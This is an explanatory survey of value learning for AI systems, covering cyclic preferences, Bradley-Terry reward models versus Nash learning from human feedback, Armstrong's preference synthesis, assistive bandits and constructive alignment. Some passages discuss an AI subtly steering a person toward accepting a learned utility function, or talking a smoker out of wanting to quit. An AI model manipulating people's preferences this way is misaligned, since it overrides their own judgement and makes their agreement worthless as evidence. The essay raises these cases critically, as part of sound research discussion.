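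The word "never" also makes the rule fragile, because under noisy choice people sometimes pick every option, and the rule would then rank nothing. The rule could instead go by what the person usually chooses, but Bernheim and Rangel object that there are many ways of counting what is usual, and that a rare situation may be the one in which she understands her options best. They would rather discard choices where there is evidence that she misunderstood her options. For example, an American visitor to Britain who looks the wrong way and steps in front of a bus has not shown that she wants to be hit. But a learner then needs a way to recognise misunderstanding, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it cannot get this kind of assumption from behaviour alone.

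#### How much the rule settles

Mandler (2008), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, objects that the rule may settle very little. One of his examples is the common finding that people demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Suppose two neighbours share a garden, and each would pay at most $10 for an extra hour in it but want at least $30 to give up an hour. Moving an hour from one to the other is an improvement for both only if the person who gains it pays $10 or less and the person who loses it receives $30 or more. No exchange meets both conditions, so the rule counts every division of the hours as optimal. If each hour one neighbour spent there also cost the other $5 in noise, the rule would still recommend no change.

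Mandler proves that the set of optimal allocations can have as many dimensions as the set of all allocations, so that any small change to an optimal allocation gives another optimal allocation. In the published version (2014), Mandler adds that even slight disagreement between a person's choices in different conditions can make every allocation optimal. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule comes close to ordinary welfare analysis when inconsistencies are small. These results are compatible. If the neighbours' limits were $19 and $21, for example, the rule would still accept every division, but the neighbours would have little to gain or lose.

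Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue instead for modelling how people choose. Such a model might show, for example, that the neighbours demand $30 only because they dislike change, which would narrow the gap, but if the model were wrong, it would narrow the gap in the wrong place.

### Majorities and pooled cycles

A learner could also settle more comparisons by requiring only a majority of a person's value functions to agree, instead of all of them. This can produce cycles, as with the professor whose majority choices of meeting place formed a cycle even though her ranking was transitive every day. Requiring all the functions to agree avoids cycles, because if every function puts A above B and B above C, every function also puts A above C.

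*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that preferences can also become cyclic when developers combine several people's judgements, even if each person's preferences are transitive. Most preference datasets involve this kind of pooling, and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) defines the preference for one response over another as the fraction of annotators who think it better.

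Suppose 40% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle even though nobody has made a mistake and each group has an ordinary ranking. A developer could avoid the cycle by fitting a separate reward model for each group. That wouldn't help with a cycle in one person's choices, because no single ranking fits those choices.

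### One cycle and two answers

Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 90%, and developers collected the same number of comparisons for each pair. Pooling alone can't explain these figures. If everyone's ranking is transitive, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) can be at most 1, a limit that Regenwetter and colleagues used to test Tversky's data. Here the total is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the same people judged all three pairs, at least 10% of them must have chosen in a cycle.

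A Bradley–Terry model has to give each answer a score anyway. The scores fit best when the model predicts as many total wins for each answer as people actually gave it. Per comparison of each pair, A has 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 wins, B has 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, and C has 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. With β = 1, setting B's score to 0 puts C at x and A at −x, where

1 / (1 + exp(−x)) + 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)) = 1.3

The solution is x ≈ 0.42, so C comes first, B second and A last.

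| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 40% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 90% | 70% |

The model gets two of the three comparisons backwards. A system that optimised these scores would always give answer C, although people prefer B to C 60% of the time. The ranking also depends on how often developers ask about each pair. If they had compared C with A less than a quarter as often as each of the other pairs, A would have come first.

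The alternative is to look for a lottery over answers that no answer beats on average. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of giving A, B and C. The margin of a win is the winning share minus the losing share, so A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.2 and C beats A by 0.8. Against A, the lottery loses 0.2 when it produces B and gains 0.8 when it produces C, so it breaks even when 0.2b = 0.8c, or b = 4c. Against B, it breaks even when 0.2a = 0.2c, or a = c. Since the probabilities add up to 1, a = 1/6, b = 2/3 and c = 1/6. The lottery also breaks even against C, because 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.8 × 1/6.

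B gets most of the probability because it loses only to A, and the lottery rarely picks A because C beats it so heavily. If C beat A every time, B's probability would rise to 5/7. In the Bradley–Terry fit, the same change would raise C's score.

### Learning from a game

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Developers train a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people would prefer one to the other. It doesn't have to derive its predictions from a score for each answer, so it can represent cycles. Two policies then compete to produce the answer that people would prefer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a von Neumann winner, and others call it a minimax winner.

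An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy, according to the preference model. If one answer beats every other, the policy always gives that answer, but a Bradley–Terry model may not rank it first. Suppose people prefer A to B and A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first because B wins most often overall, even though people slightly prefer A to either alternative.

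The two sides of the game are the same, so one policy can play against itself. In a method published by Swamy and colleagues in 2024, the policy produces several answers to a question, and each answer's reward is the share of the others that it beats. In the example, a policy that starts by giving A, B and C equally often first shifts towards C, as a Bradley–Terry learner would. But once C is common, B wins more often, and once B is common, A wins more often. A simple learner may keep cycling like this for a long time, even if its average over training approaches the equilibrium.

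Several methods aim to stop this circling. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes an earlier one, Nash-MD, which in each round mixes the current policy with the original model and then moves the policy towards answers that beat the mixture. The extragradient method of the 2025 paper calculates where an ordinary update would lead, then uses the preferences at that point to update from the starting point. The paper also stresses robustness to noise, since human judgements are noisy and expensive. Its version for neural networks is meant to stay close to the one in the proofs, which treats a policy as a table of probabilities.

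Most versions also penalise a policy for moving away from the original model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses such a game to train diffusion models. Each player's payoff is its win rate minus τ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The penalty weakens the guarantee. If the original model gives A, B and C equally often and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium in the example gives A 13% of the time, B 48% and C 39%. Always giving B would beat this policy 53% of the time.

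The proofs also assume a lot about the preference model. According to the survey, the analysis in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* assumes the model is known, while Ye and colleagues (2024) let the learner estimate it from a finite class of candidates. If annotators all prefer long answers, an accurate preference model will include that preference, and the equilibrium policy will give long answers.

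### What is lost without a single score

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think utility functions approximate human preferences at best, but even an approximate score is useful. A reward model can find the best of 64 answers with 64 scores, while comparing every pair takes 2,016 predictions. Scores from different steps can be added, and a learner can combine comparisons with corrections or demonstrations because they all depend on the same reward function.

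Win rates also don't measure how much better one answer is than another. Suppose one policy's answers always score 0, while a second policy's answers score 10 in 40% of cases and −2 in the rest. The second policy's average score is 2.8, but with β = 1 people would prefer the first policy's answer 53% of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* treats such disagreements between average score and win rate as a fault of reward optimisation, even where the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. But someone who cared about the size of the benefits might reasonably choose the second policy.

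Nash learning doesn't identify which of the conflicting judgements are mistaken. Suppose people prefer C to A 90% of the time only because C sounds more confident, and would prefer it 30% of the time if they judged the content. Judged on content, A would beat both B and C, so the best policy would always give A. The lottery gives A one time in six, and the Bradley–Terry learner never gives it. Neither method can detect the error from the comparisons.

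A lottery is a reasonable compromise when annotators disagree because their tastes differ, since a model can give different answers at different times. It is less useful for a patient whose own choices between three treatments form a cycle, because the patient will receive only one treatment, and a guarantee about average win rates is little help in deciding which.

Preference models have the same difficulty with gaps as noisy-choice models. If people pick law over music half the time, the model records 50% whether they are indifferent, disagree with one another, or cannot rank the two.

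## Values that people form as they choose and reflect

A patient whose choices between three treatments form a cycle may talk to her doctor, think about the side effects and end up with a clear ranking. A learner that watched her beforehand could not have inferred this ranking from her behaviour, because she had not formed it yet. If people's values are often like this, the existence assumption fails, and better data would not help because there is no finished value function to learn.

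New situations make the problem worse. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) gives the example of American law, which traditionally gave landowners unlimited control of the air above their land. The aeroplane raised the question of whether they could forbid flights. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946. Sotala suggests that landowners lost little from the change and that it made a new kind of travel possible. But a list of landowners' preferences from before the aeroplane would not include their reasons for wanting to own the air, so a learner could not use it to work out whether they would give up the upper part.

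Alignment research seldom addresses how people form values as they choose and reflect. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 53% treated values as static. The reviewers searched papers that cite four influential works on training models with human feedback, so the emphasis on preferences is unsurprising. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as static, so the 53% figure is unreliable.

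### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong contrasts a person who knows her reward function, as cooperative IRL assumes, with one who has only partial models of the world and clear preferences within each. Suppose an AI system asks someone what she really wants. She says money, and when the system asks if she is sure, she says yes. If the system assumes she knows her reward function, it has no reason to ask anything else and sets out to maximise her money. If it assumes she has only partial models, it treats her answer as a simplification and might ask whether she would still want the money if she couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised her.

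A cooperative IRL system could also ask this if its designers let it treat her words as imprecise. But it would assume that she already has an answer, and she may never have thought about money that buys nothing.

In 2019 Armstrong proposed a way to build a utility function from such fragments. A partial preference compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or being poor, and ignores everything else. The procedure has four main parts:

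1. Ask short hypothetical questions, and record each partial preference and how strong it is. Long questions could create the preferences they are meant to measure.
2. Group similar preferences and extend them to situations the person has not considered. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft in general.
3. Put the preferences on a common scale and add them up, giving stronger ones more weight.
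4. Adjust the weights using meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, such as a wish to be more generous.

Some meta-preferences are about the procedure, such as a wish to give simple principles extra weight. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains that the learner therefore works from the top level down, updating the procedure after each level.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smoker's craving has a weight of 3 and her concern for her health a weight of 2. If her wish to be free of the craving halves its weight, her concern for her health outweighs it by 2 to 1.5. If the wish reduces the craving's weight by only a fifth, the craving outweighs her concern by 2.4 to 2. Whether the learner concludes that she values health over smoking therefore depends on how strong it takes this wish, a meta-preference, to be.

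Designers must also make many choices that the person's answers do not settle. They must decide which mental states count as preferences, and Armstrong accepts that this is a normative assumption. They must also choose a period to average over. A short period gives momentary urges too much influence, while a long one leaves more time for the person's values to drift or for someone to manipulate them. Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, even when the person feels certain about them. In *Toy model #6*, he lets the person's rational preferences dominate only if the person puts great weight on being rational. Partial preferences can also be circular, and *Toy model piece 1* gives the example of someone who thinks Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise around the coast.

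Armstrong hopes that different reasonable choices would all lead to acceptable results. For instance, if some combination of preferences seemed to support killing everyone, a strong general preference against killing would count against it. Designers could test this by running several versions of the procedure and checking whether any produces a disastrous recommendation. So far Armstrong has illustrated parts of the procedure with toy models.

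A commenter on the proposal objected to the second step. He valued positive conscious experiences but did not know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, so he could not see how machine learning would extend his preference to every possible world. Armstrong agreed that standard methods could not yet do this.

He also expects people to resist the result, because someone told by a machine what she "really" prefers is likely to reject it. He suggests involving her in constructing the utility function, and perhaps having the system subtly steer her towards accepting one that designers are confident is safe. But if the system steers her, her acceptance is no longer evidence that it got her values right.

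### Helping someone who is still learning

People may also not know what they want because they have not tried their options. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a robot that helps such a person. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

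1. The person asks for an option, based on the rewards she has received so far.
2. The robot sees her request and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which option the robot picked and receives the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

If a person already knows her values and asks for the best option more often than any other, the robot can pick whatever she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot's expected total loss then stays finite however long the interaction continues. The same strategy can fail permanently with someone who is still learning what she values.

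Suppose a woman's usual desk layout is worth 0.5 to her every day. A new layout is worth 1 on 70% of days and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.7. She tries the new layout first, on a day when it is worth 0. Her average for it is now 0, so from then on she asks for the usual layout. The robot follows her most frequent request, or her latest one if there is a tie, so it never gives her the new layout again. She loses an average of 0.2 a day, though her repeated requests for the usual layout look like a strong preference for it.

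She would have made the same mistake alone, but a robot that knew she was learning could correct it. Chan and colleagues prove that if she asks most often for the option with the best average so far, a robot can bring the average loss per round to zero in the long run. The robot keeps trying every option, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise follows her most frequent request.

Helping too early can also hide information from the robot. In one variant, the robot decides at the start of each round whether to act or to let the person act, and it sees her choice only if it lets her act. A robot that takes over immediately never finds out what she thought of the results. The robot that Chan and colleagues trained for this variant first tried the options evenly so that she could learn about them, then watched her choose, and finally took over and picked the option it judged best. A robot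 trained to assume that she already knew her values skipped the initial trials.

The main simulations had four options and 50 rounds. Each option paid 1 with a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise paid 0, so someone who always chose the best option would earn 40 on average. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total.

| How the simulated person chose | Robot knew how she learned | Robot assumed she knew her values |
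|---|---|---|
| Usually the option with the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same option after a reward, another after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seemed likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that might still prove good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal balance of trying and using options | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed that she knew her values, its help was worse than no help in four of the five cases. When the robot had the right model, the small loss in the last row came from imperfect training, since granting every request would have changed nothing.

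The person who switched after every failure gained most from the robot's help. Alone, she keeps wasting a fixed share of her choices however long she plays. But the robot can tell from her next request exactly whether the last option succeeded, so it can do the learning for her. Across the strategies tested, the more a person's early requests revealed about the best option, the lower the pair's total loss (a correlation of −0.82).

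A designer may not need to know exactly how a person learns. The robot trained for the person in the first row also helped the next three, though usually less than a robot with the right model did. But every robot trained for another kind of person made the person in the first row worse off. All the people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues call for research on how real people learn.

In this model, the person doesn't know her own values at the start, but they already exist, because each option has a fixed average reward for her to discover. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead allows her preferences to change between rounds, but she always knows her current ones, and the sequence of changes is set before the game begins. Neither model describes someone whose preferences form in response to what the machine does.

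### What people would want after reflection

Another proposal is to aim for the preferences people would have if they thought everything through. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton defined a person's good as what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Idealising people in this way is attractive for value learning because it treats a person's present answers as a starting point and would remove errors, such as supporting a policy due to a false belief about its effects.

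However, the result may depend on the path her thinking takes. Suppose she accepts every good argument that is consistent with what she has already accepted. There is a good argument that she should give most of her income to the neediest strangers, and another that her family has first claim on it. She will accept whichever she hears first and reject the other, and further reflection of the same kind won't change her mind.

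The philosopher David Sobel raised a related problem in 1994. To compare two lives fully, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, but having lived one may change how she experiences the other. Armstrong also worries that if people reflect for a very long time, their values might drift at random until those values happen to settle.

Researchers could in principle test for path dependence by having someone reflect several times from the same starting point, with the arguments in a different order each time. But people cannot forget their earlier reflections, so researchers can only run small versions of this test with different people.

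If different paths of reflection led to different values, a system could choose to act only where those values agreed, as it could with a set of value functions. It could also leave the reflection to the person, on the view that choosing between the paths is part of deciding who to be. Designers who want the machine to carry out the reflection have to choose the procedure themselves. A commenter on Armstrong's *A theory of human values* argues that at some point people must hand over control to a method of reflection specified in advance. That method needs a justification independent of its own results.

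### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, rather than try to complete anyone's values. They propose that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. They envisage many systems with different roles and norms instead of one that maximises humanity's combined preferences.

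For example, a client might want an accounting assistant to invent a deductible expense. The aim of satisfying her preferences favours doing this, but the norms of accounting forbid it. The assistant can refuse without knowing what she wants from life. Likewise, a careers adviser can give accurate information and avoid pressure without ranking law and music for the client.

The norms are harder to apply when they conflict. Suppose a writer shows an assistant the first chapter of her novel, and an honest opinion would probably make her give up. The role calls for both honesty and encouragement, so someone has to decide how much each matters here. The people negotiating the norms may also be inconsistent or influenced by wording, as they are when they compare chatbot answers. Judging one role might be easier than ranking whole outcomes, but the paper does not test this. It sets out a research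 agenda and explicitly does not aim to argue decisively for any one claim.

### Models that include reasons

Developers already give language models written principles. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that plain text leaves the meaning of a value open, so systems can end up following slogans, and moderators can end up banning members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. They also object to using preferences to represent values, because preferences mix values with impulses, fashions and addictions. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from other people.

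They propose "thick" models of value, which would represent why something matters to a person and how it relates to her other values and to shared norms. A model might record that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. If she asked for help with her health, an assistant could work out that she wants energy and joy, and would not simply try to maximise her lifespan. The proposal also covers institutions, because a platform can turn a user's wish for connection into a target for daily active users.

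A good test of such a model would be whether it could tell a compulsive scroller from someone who spends the same amount of time on the same app to keep up with friends. This requires a standard for what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues point out that economists who exclude "distorted" preferences borrow such a standard from outside their theory. Edelman and colleagues' own approach also needs a standard, but it states that standard openly, so others can dispute it. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

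### Inferring values from other values

Reasons could also help a learner predict values that a person has never had occasion to show. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, remarks that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers it from other things that people value, such as their health. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

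V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is its value for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that the person thinks it affects. Impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of x, calculated with her own beliefs.

Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to a woman and avoiding it is worth 0, and that she thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccine is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. If she thinks a new nasal spray would cut her risk to 2% instead, the same calculation gives the spray a value of 8, although she has never chosen it. A learner that recorded only that she likes being vaccinated would have no basis for predicting what she thinks of the spray.

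De Font-Reaulx's method needs a person's beliefs as well as her values. He leaves open what a system should do if someone values smoking only because she falsely believes it hardly affects her health. He also defines the value of an outcome to a person as how she would judge it if she encountered it. This assumes that she would reach one definite judgement, so the method extends a value function to new cases but does not explain how someone forms one.

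His worked examples show how the inference would work, but he reports no experiments. One test would be to learn some of a person's values and beliefs, predict her judgements of unfamiliar outcomes, and then ask her for those judgements using several wordings. If her answers changed with the wording, even a perfect account of her reasons would not give one prediction that was correct for every wording.

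### Managing how preferences change

A machine that people use every day can also change what they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment in which people stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American election. The participants followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers cannot avoid this influence and so should govern it.

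They distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. In their model, the person's preferences and beliefs are part of the system's state, along with the outside world, and all of them can change in response to what the AI does and how it presents information. The AI tries to improve her well-being over the whole interaction, but only in ways that satisfy certain constraints. One of these limits conflict between the layers:

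Σ γ^t × D(t) ≤ ε

Here D(t) is how much the layers disagree at time t, γ discounts later disagreement, and ε is the largest total allowed. Another constraint limits how dissatisfied the person can be with what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end.

These two constraints can rule out helping a smoker who wants to quit, yet allow talking her out of wanting to. Suppose D is 1 in every week that she feels torn, γ is 1 and ε is 10. Helping her quit would take 20 weeks of conflict, which exceeds the limit, while talking her out of it would take only two and may leave her a contented smoker with no regrets. Kanwal and Tran want further constraints to keep beliefs accurate and limit manipulation, and preventing this outcome would depend mostly on those. The equations don't define manipulation or set the limits, so designers would have to do both.

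Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a stricter rule that would allow a policy only if it were at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. This rule would protect the smoker, but Kanwal and Tran object that it would probably lead to inaction in most real situations. They sketch their own framework in equations and do not report implementing it.

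### The case for keeping a value function

A value function can be useful even if it doesn't fully describe anyone's values. As the Munich research institute IEAI (2026) explains, economists have long treated satisfying people's preferences as a suitable proxy for their welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale.

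Route planning is such a task. Suppose a traveller values each minute saved at somewhere between 40 and 60 cents and has no more exact figure in mind. A toll road that saves ten minutes is worth $4 to $6 to her. A planner that assumes 50 cents a minute will correctly recommend the road if the toll is $3, because the road is worth at least $4 to her. If the toll is $4.50, the planner should ask her. The approximation works as long as the designer knows roughly how wrong it could be, and that is much harder to judge for choices between careers or political systems.

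Numbers also make trade-offs visible. The traveller can see that the planner values her time at 50 cents a minute, and she can object to that rate. If the planner were instead told to respect her time and money, it would still have to trade one against the other, but neither she nor its designers could easily tell at what rate.

Armstrong thinks human preferences are far from being a utility function, but he has other reasons for wanting his procedure to produce one. He expects utility functions to be more stable than other kinds of preferences in a system that can modify itself, and easier to transfer from one system or situation to another. A commenter who liked the agenda remained unconvinced that the result should be a utility function.

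Value functions have a large practical lead too, because developers already use reward models and most of the alternatives exist only on paper.

| Approach | What researchers have done |
|---|---|
| Reward models fitted to human choices | Built and used them widely, and tested them with real people |
| Assistive bandit | Proved theorems and tested robots on simulated people |
| Armstrong's synthesis | Described a procedure and toy models |
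| Idealised reflection | Argued for and against it |
| Role-specific norms | Argued for them and set out a research agenda |
| Thick models of value | Developed the theory and a few early implementations |
| Inferring values from other values | Given a formula and worked examples |
| Constructive alignment | Sketched a model in equations |

This lead shows that reward functions are easier to build, which is a different matter from whether they describe people correctly.

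Defenders can also argue that any system that acts has to settle conflicts somehow. If an assistant consistently resolved the conflict between honesty and encouragement, its decisions would amount to a ranking, at least within its role. But that ranking would describe the assistant's decisions, and would not show that the writer had a complete value function before she asked for an opinion. The assistant could also still leave some choices to her.

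The alternatives still need a way to handle decisions that cannot wait. Suppose a smoker tells her assistant that she wants to quit, and later asks it to order cigarettes. Both the statement and the request are sincere, and she may not have decided which matters more. The assistant can ask whether she is sure, but if she says yes, it has to either place the order or refuse.
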